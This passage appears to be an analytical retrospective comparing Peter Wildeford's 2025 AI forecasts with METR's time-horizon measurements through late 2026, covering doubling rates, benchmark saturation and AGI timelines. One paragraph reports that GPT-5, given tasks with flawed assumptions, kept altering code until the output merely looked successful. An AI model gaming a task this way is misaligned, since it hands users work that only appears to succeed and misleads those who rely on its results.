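| Wildeford's forecast | 2h 54m (1.4 to 4.4 hours) | 2 to 4 hours |
| METR's measurement | 2h 17m | 1h 53m |

Seven minutes is much smaller than METR's margin of error, and Wildeford attached no probability to the range, so this is a near miss at worst. But both measurements were well below the middle of Wildeford's forecasts, and Sonnet 4.5 was below even the slower rate's projection. One commenter in tdko's thread saw the result as support for an earlier prediction that growth would soon level off, but conceded that it was a single data point.

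Another commenter gave a better explanation, which was that METR's trend follows the longest horizon of any model so far, and Anthropic's models had been scoring below OpenAI's. Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, had a horizon of 68 minutes when o3 already had 92. Sonnet 4.5 came out 130 days after Sonnet 4 and reached 113 minutes, a rate of one doubling every six months, which is slightly faster than the long-run trend. Wildeford's mistake, if he made one, was to expect a record-level result from Sonnet 4.5 when Anthropic didn't hold the record. METR did not add Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4.5 until December.

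Sonnet 4.5's handling of flawed tasks may also have lowered its score. A programmer in the thread found that when a task contained a mistaken assumption, Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop for clarification, while GPT-5 kept changing the code until the result looked successful. The programmer preferred Sonnet's behaviour but suspected that METR's tests penalised it.

### AGI in 2027 and the automation of science

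On 15 October Wildeford drew a broader conclusion: "The hype crowd was wrong. We're not getting AGI in 2027." People who thought progress had halted were wrong too, because test results had stayed on trend all year.

The evidence for the second claim is much stronger than for the first. The longest measured horizon had risen from o3's 92 minutes to 110 for xAI's Grok 4 and then 137 for GPT-5 within four months, which is hard to reconcile with a halt in progress. But on-trend results rule out AGI in 2027 only if the bar for AGI is high. GPT-5's horizon was 6.2 doublings short of one work month. AI would reach that length in March 2029 if each doubling took seven months, but around the end of August 2027 if each took four, and the data up to October 2025 couldn't rule out the faster rate. Wildeford's flat "not" therefore depends on the view that AGI needs much more than a one-month horizon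 on software tasks. There are good arguments for that view, but the trend isn't one of them, and a low probability would have been easier to defend than a denial.

Wildeford was more careful on 2 November, after Anthropic and OpenAI both talked about automating science within three years. Wildeford thought this was too aggressive and gave a 90% interval of four to 20 years, or November 2029 to November 2045. If the remaining 10% is split evenly between earlier and later dates, the chance of automation within four years is 5%, and the chance within three years is lower. Greenblatt gave a 15% chance of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029, which is almost the same three-year period, but that target is easier because much of AI research happens entirely on computers, while most other sciences need laboratories. Wildeford still asked "What if they're right?" and wanted people to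 take the companies' statements seriously.

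## 2026: longer horizons, faster doubling and a harder measurement

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored below the middle of Wildeford's forecasts. The next large Claude models exceeded his expectations, and their horizons grew so fast that METR's tasks became too easy to measure them well. He made both forecasts, and his statements about AGI in 2027 and 2033, before December 2025, so the later measurements test his 2025 views and don't show what he has come to think since.

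### From five hours to twelve

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. METR estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, more than twice GPT-5's, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The lower bound is slightly below Sonnet 4.5's figure. The interval extends 2.1 doublings above the estimate but only 1.4 below it, because METR had plenty of tasks that a weaker model would fail but few long enough to show how much stronger Opus 4.5 might be.

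Its reliability had improved much less. Its 80% horizon was still under half an hour, compared with 25 minutes for GPT-5, and was about ten times shorter than its 50% horizon, rather than the usual four to six times.

METR revised its task suite in January 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so there were fewer and fewer that the best models couldn't do. The new version, Time Horizon 1.1, uses the same method but has 228 tasks instead of 170. METR added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones.

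*METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons on the new suite were growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months). It predicted that the slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power, because companies could then no longer increase spending on it much faster than their whole budget.

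Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 14.5 hours. METR then fixed a problem in how it fitted the curves, which lowered that estimate to about 12 hours. The fix lowered the 50% horizons of some recent models by 10–20% and raised their 80% horizons a little.

The correction is much smaller than the remaining uncertainty. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that the suite was nearly saturated. A saturated test no longer separates the best models because they solve almost all of it. The suite also has few very long tasks, and METR has to guess how long people take on those more often than it does for shorter tasks.

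Suppose a model's success falls off at a typical rate as tasks get longer (β = 0.6 in the formula for the fitted curve), and the longest tasks are only ten in number and take eight hours each. If the model solves six of them, its horizon is about 13 hours. If it solves eight, the horizon triples to about 40 hours.

Even so, these two models did more to separate the slow and fast trends than GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 had. Continuing both rates from o3's 92 minutes gives:

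| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Days after o3's release | 222 | 295 |
| Doubling every seven months | 3h 9m | 4h 0m |
| Doubling every four months | 5h 25m | 8h 12m |
| METR's measurement | 4h 49m | about 12h |
| METR's 95% interval | 1h 49m to 20h 25m | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Opus 4.5's result was closer to the faster rate's prediction, but its interval includes both predictions. For Opus 4.6, the slower rate gives four hours, which is below the entire interval. The comparison is rough because METR measured o3's 92 minutes on the old suite. Starting from the 110 minutes in METR's revised paper raises the slower prediction to 4 hours 47 minutes, which is still too low. The four-month rate had given predictions that were too high for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, but its prediction for Opus 4.6 was too low.

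### The November update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

A simple check is to start from the one-hour horizon of March 2025 and continue it for 20 months:

- doubling every seven months: 2^(20/7) = 7.2 hours
- doubling every four months: 2^(20/4) = 32 hours
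- doubling every 3.6 months: 2^(20/3.6) = 47 hours

The 27-hour figure is close to the four-month projection and nearly four times the seven-month one. Taken at face value, it implies a doubling every 4.2 months. That is slower than METR's 3.6 months, but the two end points come from different tasks. If the new tasks are harder for AI than older ones of the same length, 27 hours understates the growth. A fitted trend also uses all the models between the end points and need not pass through either one.

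METR's estimate had not shown the expected slowdown by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months equals tenfold growth a year. But a trend fitted to many models would take a while to show a recent slowdown.

Measuring more capable models requires longer tasks, which are expensive. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, 12 hours was already close to the most that METR's earlier suite could measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of writing the tasks. If task lengths had to grow as fast as horizons, the cost would rise tenfold every year.

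### Checkable work and judgment

Wildeford's main caveat is that easily checked software skills overstate progress towards AGI. METR's November update tested this more directly than its earlier work had. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, but did much worse on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

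Designing a useful evaluation is a hard test that many people would also fail. But AI would have to do this work to automate AI research, so the result is more relevant to AGI than another coding score.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its combined index of benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which models had no external tools, did not speed up in the same way. Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it might have missed a change.

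Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between AI performance on checkable work and on other work is widening. Naam converts models' scores on Epoch's index into estimated METR horizons and compares them with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their models perform in real internal work. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

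The 133-fold gap is probably too large. Naam's 26.7 hours is for 80% success, but METR's November figure of 27 hours is for 50%. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models, METR would measure 4.5 to 7 hours, and the gap would be 22-fold to 34-fold.

A gap of about 33-fold is still large, equal to about five doublings. If it stayed constant, real work would trail METR's tasks by about a year and a half at the current pace. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR-based extrapolation. If that difference persisted, the delay would keep growing, but four months of data from one company aren't enough to establish that it will. METR found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, which rules out a complete standstill but not a widening gap.

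Wildeford's caveat has therefore held up well as a description of what AI can do, but its implications for when AGI will arrive are less clear.

### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

Wildeford also warned that test questions can leak into training data. These leaks distort a result most when it depends on very few questions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's original tasks had estimated lengths of one to four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 made their progress.

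If a model solves eight of those 14 tasks instead of seven, its success rate rises from 50% to 57%. On a curve with a typical slope, that increase corresponds to a horizon about 40% longer. The real effect would be smaller, because METR fits the curve to all the tasks together. But a company that trained a model on a few similar problems could still shift the model's result noticeably without making it more capable in general.

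The long-run trend does not depend on these tasks. Time horizons doubled more than 14 times between GPT-2 (two seconds) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours), and only two of those doublings fall between one and four hours. Models kept improving beyond four hours, as measured on a suite with more long tasks.

This defends METR's trend well, but it defends Wildeford's readings of individual models less well. The forecasts and METR's results for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all fell between one and four hours. When Wildeford said GPT-5 was on trend, much of the evidence for its exact horizon came from those 14 tasks.

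Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes a broader criticism, calling METR's software tasks contrived and unrealistic and objecting that METR took its human completion times from a very small, biased sample of its peers. The evidence from real work supports the complaint about the tasks. The complaint about the sample casts more doubt on the horizons themselves than on their growth, because an error that scales every horizon equally leaves the doubling time unchanged.

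### Horizons are less certain than doubling times

ErnestScribbler tested how uncertainty in the human times affects METR's horizons. METR treats each task's time as exact, even when it rests on one or two successful attempts or on an estimate. Including that uncertainty widened the intervals around models' horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

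The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler noted that stronger people may have done the harder tasks, but could not test this without more data from METR. They would have finished those tasks sooner than the people who did the easier ones would have, making long tasks look shorter than they are. In that case, AI has improved faster than METR's trend indicates.

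Another problem is that METR's formula assumes each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount, which may not be true. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, drops this assumption and estimates how difficulty rises with task length from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty rises steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

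This quirk of the tasks weakens the evidence that was available in spring 2025, because it may have produced part of the fast growth that METR measured in 2024. GPT-4's horizon was about five minutes in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour two years later, so the leading models had crossed most of the flat stretch in between. The quirk doesn't explain the growth since then. Every leading model from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards has been well past 30 minutes, so the case for a fast trend is now better than it was when Wildeford first used it.

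The estimated horizon also depends on how it is defined. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to that of the people METR tested, instead of to 50%. Opus 4.5 had nearly caught up with those people on METR's tasks, so the curves of success rate against task length are close together, and the calculation gives an absurd horizon of 444 billion minutes, or 844,000 years. If better-paid people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon drops to 35.9 minutes. The projected date at which AI reaches human level moves much less, from early to late 2026.

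At the current pace, a 2.3-fold error in the time horizon shifts an AGI forecast by only a little over four months, but the error is larger than the difference Wildeford was looking for in GPT-5.

### AGI in 2027, a year later

In October 2025 Wildeford dismissed AGI in 2027 outright. On METR's trend, AI is now likely to reach a one-month (167-hour) software horizon that year. Getting there from 27 hours takes 2.6 doublings, and at 3.6 months each, they would be complete in early September 2027. A horizon of one work year would follow around October 2028, and one of ten work years in autumn 2029. Even if doublings slowed to seven months again, AI would reach one month in June 2028. Wildeford's dismissal therefore depends even more than before on AGI requiring skills that these tasks don't measure.

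Several forecasters shortened their dates during 2026. On 14 January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20, and Cotra added some time in case the recent pace was faster. By 5 March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original 24, so the January forecast may have been better than Cotra thought in March, but it is difficult to score because the November figure comes from the new, harder tasks.

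The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, had by then started to rely less on METR's horizons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed two serious weaknesses in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*: nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to fully automated coding, and forecasters disagree strongly about whether the trend should accelerate. Lifland and his colleagues preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They track the uplift minus one, so that a tool with no effect counts as zero, and project its doublings forward. Their forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

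The large change came in November, after METR examined Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the group's earliest forecast had been a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

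Readers can't fully check the evidence for this revision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A superhuman AI researcher is also a narrower target than AGI, so one could arrive in 2027 without proving Wildeford wrong, although AGI might follow soon after.

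Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought many of them should have shortened their timelines months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the speed-up.

AI companies' own forecasts have a fairly good record. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that he, superforecasters and AI researchers had mostly expected too little. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18. If the same ratio held over longer periods, automating science, which Anthropic and OpenAI hoped to do in three years, would take three to nine. Most of that range falls within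 Wildeford's interval of four to 20 years.
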